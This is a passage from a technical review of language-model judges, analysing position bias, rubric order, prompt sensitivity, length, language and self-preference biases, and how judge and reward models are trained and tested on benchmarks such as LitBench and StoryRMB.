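However, the researchers measured that difference using the judges' own verdicts, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 40% of the pairs for two models. Each of those pairs gives both models half a win, so neither can win more than 80% overall, which is 30 points from an even split. A high flip rate therefore makes the difference look smaller, and part of the relation between the two comes from how the difference was measured. Brocai and Becker's study of school texts is better evidence, because teachers supplied the quality ratings.

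### How position bias pushes accuracy toward chance

A simple model shows how a judge that can tell good responses from bad ones may still score close to 50%. It works in log-odds: a probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The logistic function

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

turns log-odds back into a probability. Let d be the judge's preference for the better response and b its preference for the first position, both in log-odds. The judge picks the better response with probability s(d + b) when that response comes first, and s(d − b) when it comes second. If the order is random,

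single-order accuracy = [s(d + b) + s(d − b)] / 2.

If the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent draws,

both-order accuracy = s(d + b) × s(d − b).

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for language model judges, with a separate b for each judge. A negative b means the judge favors the second response, and it gives the same accuracies as a positive b of the same size.

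The table shows what happens to a judge with a modest preference for the better response, d = 0.5, as its position bias grows.

| Position bias b | Right when the better response is first | Right when it is second | Single-order accuracy | Both-order accuracy | Verdict changes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 39% | 47% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 31% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 17% | 77% |
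| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 3% | 96% |

At b = 4, the judge is almost indistinguishable from a coin flip in a single order, and far below the coin-flipper's 25% when both verdicts must be right. Yet d is still 0.5, so the judge has the same information about quality in every row. That information shows up in the pairs on which it gives the same verdict twice. The ratio of pairs it gets right twice to pairs it gets wrong twice is

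e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d),

and b cancels out. With d = 0.5, the judge is right on 73% of its consistent pairs in every row, though at b = 4 only 4% of pairs are consistent.

A larger quality difference partly protects accuracy from position bias. With d = 2, single-order accuracy is 88% without position bias, 74% at b = 2 and 56% at b = 4.

Independent draws are the least realistic part of this model, since many judges nearly always repeat their verdicts. If a judge is instead perfectly repeatable, and d varies between pairs in a logistic distribution centered on 0.5, swapping the order changes its verdict exactly when d is smaller in size than b. Its single-order accuracy is the same as in the table, but its both-order accuracy is 62% at b = 0, 18% at b = 2 and 3% at b = 4. Position bias therefore lowers both-order accuracy even more for a repeatable judge, because without that bias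 the judge would never contradict itself.

On the retested pairs of creative writing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 58.4% accuracy and changed its verdict on 62% of pairs when the order was swapped. Under the model, if every pair had the same d and b, these figures would imply a d of about 0.47 and a b with a magnitude of about 1.2. Removing the position bias would then raise accuracy to only about 62%, so most of the errors would remain.

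A researcher can't separate d from b by showing a pair in only one order. A judge that picks the better response 92% of the time when it comes first might have d = 2.5 and no position bias, or d = 0.5 and b = 2. Showing the pair in the other order too gives both values, because d is half the sum of the two log-odds of picking the better response and b is half their difference. Cai and colleagues prove that a researcher doesn't have to show every pair twice to estimate b. For example, the judge could see A before B, B before C, and C before A. The quality differences around this loop cancel out, so the three log-odds of choosing the first response add up to 3b.

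### Position bias in 2026

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 of their judges. They showed each pair in both orders and defined the bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favored the response shown first. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-4o 0.045 and GPT-5.4 0.083.

Two of the judges were highly repeatable but strongly biased. Krippendorff's alpha across repeated verdicts was 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.988 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini's position bias was 0.125. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable, so repeating a request can't show whether a judge favors one position.

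The size of the bias figures is doubtful. When a judge picks the same response in both orders, it picks each position once, so if ties are rare, the bias can't exceed half the order flip rate. But the reported bias is slightly larger than the whole flip rate for both Qwen 3 8B (0.192 against 0.189) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125 against 0.122). The published figures may be the full difference between the two orders, or ties may have lowered the first position's share.

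The flip rates are easier to interpret. The table gives some of the 17 judges for which Norman and colleagues report them.

| Judge | Verdict changed, MT-Bench | Verdict changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
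| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

When the order of responses was swapped, judges changed their verdicts on an average of 9.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17.3% of JudgeBench pairs, but the best two judges changed theirs less often on JudgeBench. The log-odds model suggests why. Position rarely overcomes a judge's strong preference for the correct answer when it can solve the question, but if it can't, it may find both responses equally convincing, so even a small position bias decides the verdict.

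Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason at length would each have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. These results are weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces the bias, because the researchers turned reasoning off for the other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and kept it very short for Gemini.

### One model, two very different results

A single model's bias can differ widely between studies. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining human and model verdicts, had three judges compare pairs of SummEval summaries in both orders. The prompt allowed ties and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

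| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | First position both times | Second position both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary was shown second, in both orders, on 794 of its 908 order-dependent pairs, and whichever was shown first on one. Zhang and colleagues estimate a bias that corresponds to b = −4.7 in the notation above.

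The main SummEval experiment used 1,000 pairs. If this comparison used the same pairs, Haiku changed its verdict on 91% of them. Its single-order accuracy would then have been at most 54.6%, even if it judged the other 92 pairs correctly. Position bias alone would have brought it close to chance, although the same model agreed with 83.1% of the correct labels on JudgeBench.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a position bias of only 0.041 for Haiku. By their definition, the SummEval figure would be about 0.4.

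Both results can be right. MT-Bench includes pairs from models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, and position is less likely to change the verdict when quality differs that much. Two summaries of the same news article are often closer in quality. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because with b = −4.7, Haiku would need to assign more than 99% probability to its choice on most MT-Bench pairs to change its verdict on only 12.3% of them.

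The bias itself probably differed too. On SummEval, Haiku had to answer with one letter, while Norman and colleagues recorded written reasoning along with the verdicts. The instructions and the kind of text also differed. Neither study tested Haiku on both datasets with one prompt, so we don't know how much each factor contributed. A value of b therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and task, and someone who uses Haiku as a judge can't assume that either result will apply to their own prompt and task.

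Other models show the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs, about a third of SummEval pairs, 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs and 78.7% of the retested creative writing pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on about 14% of SummEval pairs but 62.0% of the creative writing pairs.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a language model judged which of two responses showed more of some feature, such as the use of technical terms. It often strongly preferred one of the two answer options, regardless of the order of the responses. Which option it preferred, and how strongly, depended on the feature and the wording of the question.

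### The order of the options in a rubric

Pointwise scoring avoids the effect of response order, but the judge often picks its score from a rubric, and the order of the descriptions in the rubric can affect which score it picks.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six open-weight models. For a scale from 1 to 5, they showed each text with the list of scores in ten different orders. Five orders ran upward, each from a different starting score, and five ran downward. Every score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that responded only to the text would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gave.

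| Judge | First option chosen, SummEval | Last option chosen, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last on all four datasets in the study. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias. Changing the length of the scale didn't remove the models' bias. For five of the six judges, it was smallest with three or five options and largest with two or nine.

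On the datasets with several responses to each prompt, changing the order of the rubric changed which response scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those responses may have been nearly equal in quality, so the changes aren't necessarily errors. But they are common enough to matter when a developer uses scores to pick the best response or to train a model.

Xu and colleagues also found that when one prompt covers several scoring criteria, the order of the criteria affects the scores. G-Eval avoids this problem because it scores one criterion at a time.

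### What causes position bias

Most language models process text from left to right, so they can take the first response into account when processing the second, but not the other way around. This explains how order can matter, but not why some judges favor the first response and others the second, or why one judge can do both.

Another possible cause is the label. Most prompts also label the first response "A" or "Assistant 1", so swapping the responses changes which one has that label. A judge that tends to answer "A" will therefore appear to favor the first position. A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping the responses in place and exchanging only their labels.

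The rubric experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of position. Each score appears equally often in every position, so a preference for a particular number, such as 4, cancels out. Several models still favored certain positions, so labels can't be the only cause of the bias in this experiment. It also shows that a judge can have position bias without comparing two responses.

Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects on position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how far a judge's preference moved after a swap. Reasoning sometimes lowered the average change, but it always raised the average squared change, which gives extra weight to large changes, so it made extreme cases worse. When judges ranked a whole list of responses, however, a method with an intermediate reasoning step had the least position bias.

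Finding what causes position bias inside a model requires access to its internals, which companies don't provide for many of the models that people use as judges. Shi and colleagues could compare closed models only by family, and their three open Llama models were too few to separate the effects of size and architecture. They cite methods that reduce position bias by changing a model's internal computation, including one that rescales a single dimension. Swap experiments can test whether such a change works, but they can't identify the internal cause by themselves.

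## Experiments that change the prompt, repeat the request or vary surface features

Verdicts can change even when the order of the responses stays the same. Researchers have sent judges the same request many times, reworded the instructions, and compared responses that differ in length, language or author. Most of these changes move a judge's average accuracy by a few points, but some can lower it to chance or below.

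### Asking again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The pairs were deliberately close. When the judges scored the responses separately, one side averaged 9.3 out of 10 and the other 9.4.

The mean repeat flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a few pairs caused most of the changes. Each judge had eight pairs with a flip rate above 20% and at least eight on which it never changed its verdict. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56%, because its most common verdict got 44% of the votes. A rate above 50% was possible only because the judge could also call a tie.

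Two runs would disagree about a fifth of the time on these pairs, because with two possible verdicts and a repeat flip rate of r, the disagreement rate is 2r(1 − r). Yagubyan describes the average as one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, which is too low.

A single verdict matched the majority of the judge's own 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 votes on average. Three votes would have been enough if every pair had the same 13.6% rate, but even 50 were too few for the 15 least stable pairs.

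These figures measure stability, not correctness. The study has no reference labels, and a judge that always chose the worse response would have a repeat flip rate of zero. To see what flips could do to accuracy, suppose a judge's majority verdict is right with probability a, and a share r of its verdicts depart from the majority whether or not the majority is right. With two possible verdicts,

single-verdict accuracy = 0.5 + (1 − 2r)(a − 0.5).

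If 13.6% of single verdicts differ from the majority verdict (r = 13.6%), a judge whose majority verdict is right 80% of the time is right about 72% of the time on single verdicts. The actual drop is probably smaller, because judges change their verdicts most often on close pairs, where the majority verdict is also less reliable.

The average is imprecise because it comes from only 29 pairs, and the 95% interval for each judge runs from about 8% to 20%. The order of the responses also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips may come from position bias. Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Other judges, including two that Norman and colleagues tested, repeat their verdicts more reliably.

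### Rewording the instructions

Yagubyan also gave both judges a second prompt that asked for the same thing in different words, with step-by-step instructions. Each judge judged each of ten pairs 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair (25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 49%). The wording may not explain all five changes, because some majorities might also have changed if the judges had seen the first prompt another 20 times.

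*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators chose a winner or a tie for each pair on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve model judges did the same with three versions of the prompt. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

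By contrast, *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts hardly affected the ranking of judges. The study tested 25 open-weight models with 15 prompting methods. The models' ranking with the simplest method had a Spearman correlation of 0.983 with their ranking by average accuracy over all 15. The two findings are compatible because the 25 models ranged from about 50% to 84% accuracy, so a change of a few points rarely altered their order. First place in a single language and criterion, however, can depend on a very small difference.

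Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, try to use this sensitivity. They reword each prompt several times and collect a full set of comparisons between models for each version. They then check each set for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, discard the sets with too many cycles, and compute a ranking from the rest.

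Consistency is only indirect evidence of good judgment, though. A judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle unless lengths tie, so the filter would keep all its verdicts. A judge that guesses can also pass. With three models and no ties, coin flips avoid a cycle in six of the eight possible outcomes. With five models, they avoid one only about 12% of the time, so the filter catches guessing more often when there are more models to compare.

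### Which prompts help

Liu, Shi and colleagues used four sets of pairs: the ordinary part of LLMBar, its adversarial part, MT-Bench, and a set of summaries written to specific requirements. In the adversarial pairs, the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. Every pair has one better response and accuracy is averaged over both orders of the responses, so chance is 50%. The base prompt asks only for a verdict. The table shows averages over the 25 models, with changes in percentage points.

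| Method | Accuracy | Change from base prompt | Change on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze each response alone, then compare (PrePair) | 67.9% | +1.7 | +8.3 |
| Use a reference answer from GPT-4o | 67.7% | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Write a reference answer first | 67.1% | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| Base prompt | 66.2% | n/a | n/a |
| Reason first, majority of nine verdicts | 66.2% | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Reason first | 65.6% | −0.6 | +0.1 |
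| Debate between several roles, two rounds | 62.3% | −3.9 | −0.1 |
| Compare several aspects in one answer | 60.8% | −5.4 | −12.7 |

The gains are small and come mostly from the adversarial pairs. PrePair lowered accuracy on the summaries by 2.2 points. Comparing responses on aspects such as accuracy, fluency and safety did the most harm, probably because a polished response that ignores the instruction can still win on most of them.

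Weaker models tended to gain more. With the best method for each set of pairs, Mistral 7B improved by an average of 9.4 points and Llama 3.1 405B by 3.2. Both figures overstate what a user would gain, because the researchers picked the best method using the same pairs on which they measured the gains. No method made the weakest model, Gemma 2B, a useful judge, and it averaged 50.3% across all 15.

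A prompt can also help on one test and hurt on another. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on MT-Bench with the base prompt and between 83.2% and 84.0% with the prompts from three popular benchmarks. On adversarial pairs, it scored 84.5% with the base prompt and between 70.2% and 78.8% with the others. With the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, GPT-4o scored almost six points lower on these pairs but almost six points higher on JudgeBench. Writing an answer is most likely to help when the question has a correct answer that the judge can find.

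Asking for reasons before the verdict had mixed effects in PRIMEAPE too. Mikhailov and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance across labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Asking for reasons raised the judges' average score by 1.4 points when the judge covered all five criteria in one answer, but lowered it by 1.5 when it judged each criterion in a separate request. In the single-answer setting, the three weakest judges gained 7 points on average, probably because they gave more readable verdicts, while six of the other nine got worse.

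These results concern explanations that a prompt asks for. They don't contradict o3-mini's large gains on JudgeBench when it reasoned for longer, because OpenAI trained that model to reason.

When ties are allowed, judges call them much less often than people do. The PRIMEAPE annotators called a tie on 13.8% of pairs for overall quality and 94.6% for safety. A judge that always gave the most common label for each language and criterion would be right 66.0% of the time, and only one of the twelve judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, at 68.8%. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters were right only 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner, while choosing randomly among the three labels would be right 33% of the time. The study didn't run the same prompts without a tie option, so it doesn't show whether offering one helps judges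 tell better responses from worse ones.

### Seeing both responses at once

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) introduce PrePair in *The Comparative Trap*. They argue that showing two responses together draws a judge's attention to features that are easy to compare, such as length or confidence, and away from whether each response follows the instruction.

In their illustration, the instruction is to compute the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One response is a friendly sentence with the wrong answer, 2x + 5, and the other is just the correct answer, "4x + 5". With PrePair, the judge first writes an assessment of each response without seeing the other, then reads both assessments and chooses. This takes three requests per pair instead of one, although a judge can reuse an assessment when the same response appears in other pairs.

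The table shows accuracy on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs, where chance is 50%. The pointwise judges used G-Eval's probability-weighted scores.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | n/a | 40.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

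PrePair raised pairwise accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues report an improvement of 24.48%, which is the average relative gain and gives the most weight to judges that started with low accuracy. GPT-4o judged one more pair correctly out of 319 with PrePair.

To check whether the separate requests mattered, the researchers also had the judges assess each response individually with both in view. Five of the six judges gained at most 2.5 points from this, so most of their improvement came from hiding the other response. For Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the 22-point gain came from individual assessment alone.

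The researchers read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described a weakness in the worse response but still chose that response.

LLMBar probably exaggerates the advantage of judging responses separately (pointwise) rather than together (pairwise), because Zeng and colleagues selected pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong in direct comparisons. That selection affects pointwise judges less, which may help explain why the gap between pointwise and pairwise accuracy was 16 points for GPT-3.5, a model from the ChatGPT family, and 2 points for GPT-4o.

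On MT-Bench, the four GPT models did 5 to 17 points better with pairwise comparison than with pointwise scoring. Some of that difference may come from ties, which are common with whole-number scores. Llama 3.1 8B did about 13 points better with pointwise scoring, even on MT-Bench. PrePair made little difference to GPT-4o on MT-Bench and lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3 points, so PrePair makes most sense for a weaker judge and for pairs that might contain attractive but wrong responses.

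Newer models can still fall for surface features, as the lower scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 on JudgeBench-Pro show.

### Length

Judges and people both often choose longer responses, so the useful figure is the difference between their rates. In PRIMEAPE, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did in 60.2% of the same comparisons. Ten of the twelve judges favored length more than people did, so at least three of the five best must have done so.

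The difference averages 4.7 points but depends strongly on how unequal the lengths are. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response about equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did.

Longer responses also differ in content, as Mikhailov and colleagues point out, so some of this gap may reflect a preference for extra detail rather than length. Separating the two would require adding words to a response without adding information.

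### Language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on exam questions in 15 languages. The judge chose between the correct answer and a wrong one for 11,478 questions in each language. When both answers were in the same language, each pair appeared in both orders, and chance was 50%.

Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B were close to chance. The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business. These differences could arise without any preference between responses, because a judge that understands a question poorly has to guess.

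When one answer was in English and the other in another language, most judges favored English despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore language. The researchers measured this bias as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that always chose English would score 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, for an average of 50%. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal no inconsistency.

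One possible explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Its correlation with the judges' preferences was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Taking the language into account improved the prediction further, especially for Yoruba.

Differences between languages don't always follow this pattern when judges are compared with human opinion. In PRIMEAPE, judges agreed with people best in Hindi. Annotators rated only 2% of the Hindi pairs as ties for overall quality, so the judges' tendency to avoid ties did little to lower their agreement. Each language other than English also had only about 20 instructions.

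### A judge's own responses

A judge may favor its own responses for reasons other than bias. They may be better, or the judge may choose a worse one because it finds the question hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They take questions that the judge answered wrongly and measure the probability that it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. Then they replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measure again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

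Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. That average includes judges that favored themselves less than they favored other models, so some of the other judges have more self-preference left than the average suggests. The table gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
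|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 0.9 points |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, the larger models show more self-preference. However, they answered few questions wrongly, so the figures for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B are based on only 50 and 58 questions. The findings were similar when the researchers used only replacements with the same wrong answer, so a judge repeating the mistake that led to its answer can't be the whole explanation. Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help, and it seemed to increase the effect in Qwen models.

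Other 2026 studies also find that self-preference persists in capable models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could worsen it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with both people and unrelated judges, and found self-preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model. The largest was GPT-5's 11-point preference for GPT-4's responses. Self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, and weakest for safety.

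Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the effect about 8% smaller, and removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken it.

The newest evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tested six frontier models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from its own work. The models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Because the alternative was human work, the result could reflect a general preference for AI-made work or a failure to notice flaws. Either would make a model less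 reliable at checking its own work.

### Which effects are largest

The table ranks the effects roughly by size. The studies used different judges and measures, so neighboring rows could easily change places.

| Source of error | Measured size | Can it bring a judge near chance by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling too few ties | 6% accuracy where guessing gives 33% | Yes, if most correct labels are ties |
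| Attractive but wrong responses | 36% accuracy where guessing gives 50% | Yes, for weaker judges |
| Unfamiliar language | Accuracy close to 50% in Yoruba and Swahili | Yes, for some models |
| Self-preference | Usually 5 to 11 points, up to 23 on the judge's own wrong answers | Only where its own response is often the worse one |
| Prompting method | From −5 to +2 points on average, and −13 to +8 on adversarial pairs | Only if the judge is already close to chance |
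| Repeating the request | A fall from 80% to about 72% at the average flip rate | On individual pairs, but not on average |
| Length | 5 points on average, 9 when one response is twice as long | Not on ordinary pairs |

Stronger models are much better at rejecting attractive but wrong responses, with scores rising from 36% for GPT-3.5 to 86% for GPT-4o. Self-preference has not shrunk in the same way. A developer can largely avoid it by choosing a judge from a different model family than the systems it compares, which is simpler than removing it with a better prompt.

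## What training a judge changes

Training has raised a small judge model's accuracy by 20 points or more on some tests, while changing the prompt usually moves a judge's accuracy by a few points. The gains from training are largest on pairs that resemble the training data and can almost vanish on other pairs.

### Training a judge that answers in words

To train a judge, researchers start with pairs of responses for which they already know the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways to use these pairs.

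Supervised fine-tuning teaches a judge to imitate written judgments. A stronger model, called the teacher, compares the two responses and explains its verdict. The researchers keep the explanations that end in the correct verdict and train the judge to give each word in them a higher probability, given the words before it. Because the judge is trained only on these explanations, it gets no direct information about what a bad judgment looks like.

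Direct preference optimization also makes use of the teacher's mistakes. For each pair of responses, the researchers collect a judgment with the correct verdict (y⁺) and one with the wrong verdict (y⁻). Let p be the probability that the judge now gives to a judgment, and p₀ the probability it gave before training. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

−log s(β × [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

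where s is the logistic function and β controls how closely the judge stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the correct judgment gains probability relative to the wrong one.

Reinforcement learning trains a judge without a teacher. The judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict is correct. In one common version, the judge tries the same pair several times, and each reward is compared with the group's average. If a correct verdict gets 1, a wrong one gets 0, and three of four attempts are correct, the average is 0.75. Each correct attempt is then 0.25 above the average and the wrong one is 0.75 below it, so training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong one less likely. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from that pair.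 Because the reward depends only on the verdict, bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict still gets the full reward.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model gives each response a number r. Developers usually train it with the loss

−log s(r(better) − r(worse)).

This loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats r as a response's strength and s(r(better) − r(worse)) as the probability that the better response wins. If both responses get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better response is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Pairs that the judge gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

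A scalar reward model can't have position bias because it scores each response separately, using only the instruction and that response.

A trained judge can still learn to prefer something other than quality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) initially collected pairs of stories in which the preferred story was the longer one 65.25% of the time. A model trained on those pairs could reach the same accuracy by always choosing the longer story. Training would reward this, because giving every longer story 0.63 extra points and ignoring everything else would lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.646. The researchers removed that reward by dropping pairs until the preferred story was longer about half the time. When they skipped this step, the trained model strongly preferred longer stories.

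Judges that see both responses can learn a position bias if the better response comes first too often in their training data. Fein and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses when training their judges.

### LitBench

The stories in LitBench come from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts and readers upvote the stories they like. In each pair, the story with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the more popular story to be the newer one, so its lead couldn't come from having been online longer.

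The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onward. The researchers ran the prompted judges on each test pair in both orders and averaged the results, so chance is 50% for every row of the table.

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompted | 59.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 73.1% |
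| Generative reward model with written reasoning | Trained | 72% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | Trained | 78% |
| Scalar reward model built on Llama 8B | Trained | 78% |

The standard error is about 0.9 points, so the five-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be luck. The gap between the two Llama models is larger, with training adding about 20 points at the same size.

Some of the lead over Claude may come from learning what Reddit users upvote. The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by testing six prompts, three of which asked the judge to predict upvotes, and keeping the best one for each model family. But 43,827 training examples contain far more information about those readers than a prompt does. In a separate analysis, a simple model using only a few dozen interpretable story features predicted 61.2% of the preferences. Sustained first-person narration counted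 most heavily against a story, though avoiding it isn't a general rule of good fiction.

Careful selection of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A small reward model reached 65% accuracy when trained on a less filtered set of 395,000 pairs, and 70% when trained on another of 1.03 million. It was more accurate when trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

Written reasoning lowered the judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. The explanations that the judge imitated may also have contributed to the drop, because GPT-4.1 wrote them and itself scored only 70.2% on this test.

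To test whether the scalar model could judge new stories, the researchers used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowdworkers compared the two, casting 10 to 13 votes per pair. They preferred the story the model had picked as best 56.4% of the time. The preprint (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gave the result as 57% against 41% and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance.

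This is weak support for the model. The standard error would be more than two points even if all the votes were independent, and votes on the same pair aren't. If the model's scores mean anything, the best and worst of 64 stories should also differ more than two random ones. But the crowdworkers may have disagreed a lot, in which case no judge could have matched many of their votes.

In an appendix to the published version, the researchers gave their best model, which was 78% accurate on Reddit stories, a harder test. They ran it on five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of AI-written text and edited drafts. It scored 66.8% on one set of 301 pairs and 53.8% on 1,959 pairs from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. On the other three sets it scored 50.2%, 47.8% and 47.2%. Over all 4,736 pairs it was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

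### StoryRMB and StoryReward

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, tested judges on StoryRMB, a benchmark with 1,133 items. Each item has one preferred story and three others, and a judge is correct only if it ranks the preferred story first. Chance is therefore 25%. The best existing model, a prompted GPT-4o, scored 66.3%.

A rough conversion shows what this means for pairs. Suppose the three other stories are equally good, and the chance of ranking a story first follows the four-way version of the Bradley-Terry model. Then a judge that picks the preferred story from four with probability P would pick it from two with probability

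3P / (1 + 2P).

The table uses this formula for the last column.

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy with four stories | Equivalent with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 14.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 24.3% | 49% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar reward model | 49.7% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 53.5% | 78% |
| StoryReward-Llama | Trained on stories | 61.4% | 83% |
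| GPT-4o | Prompted | 66.3% | 86% |
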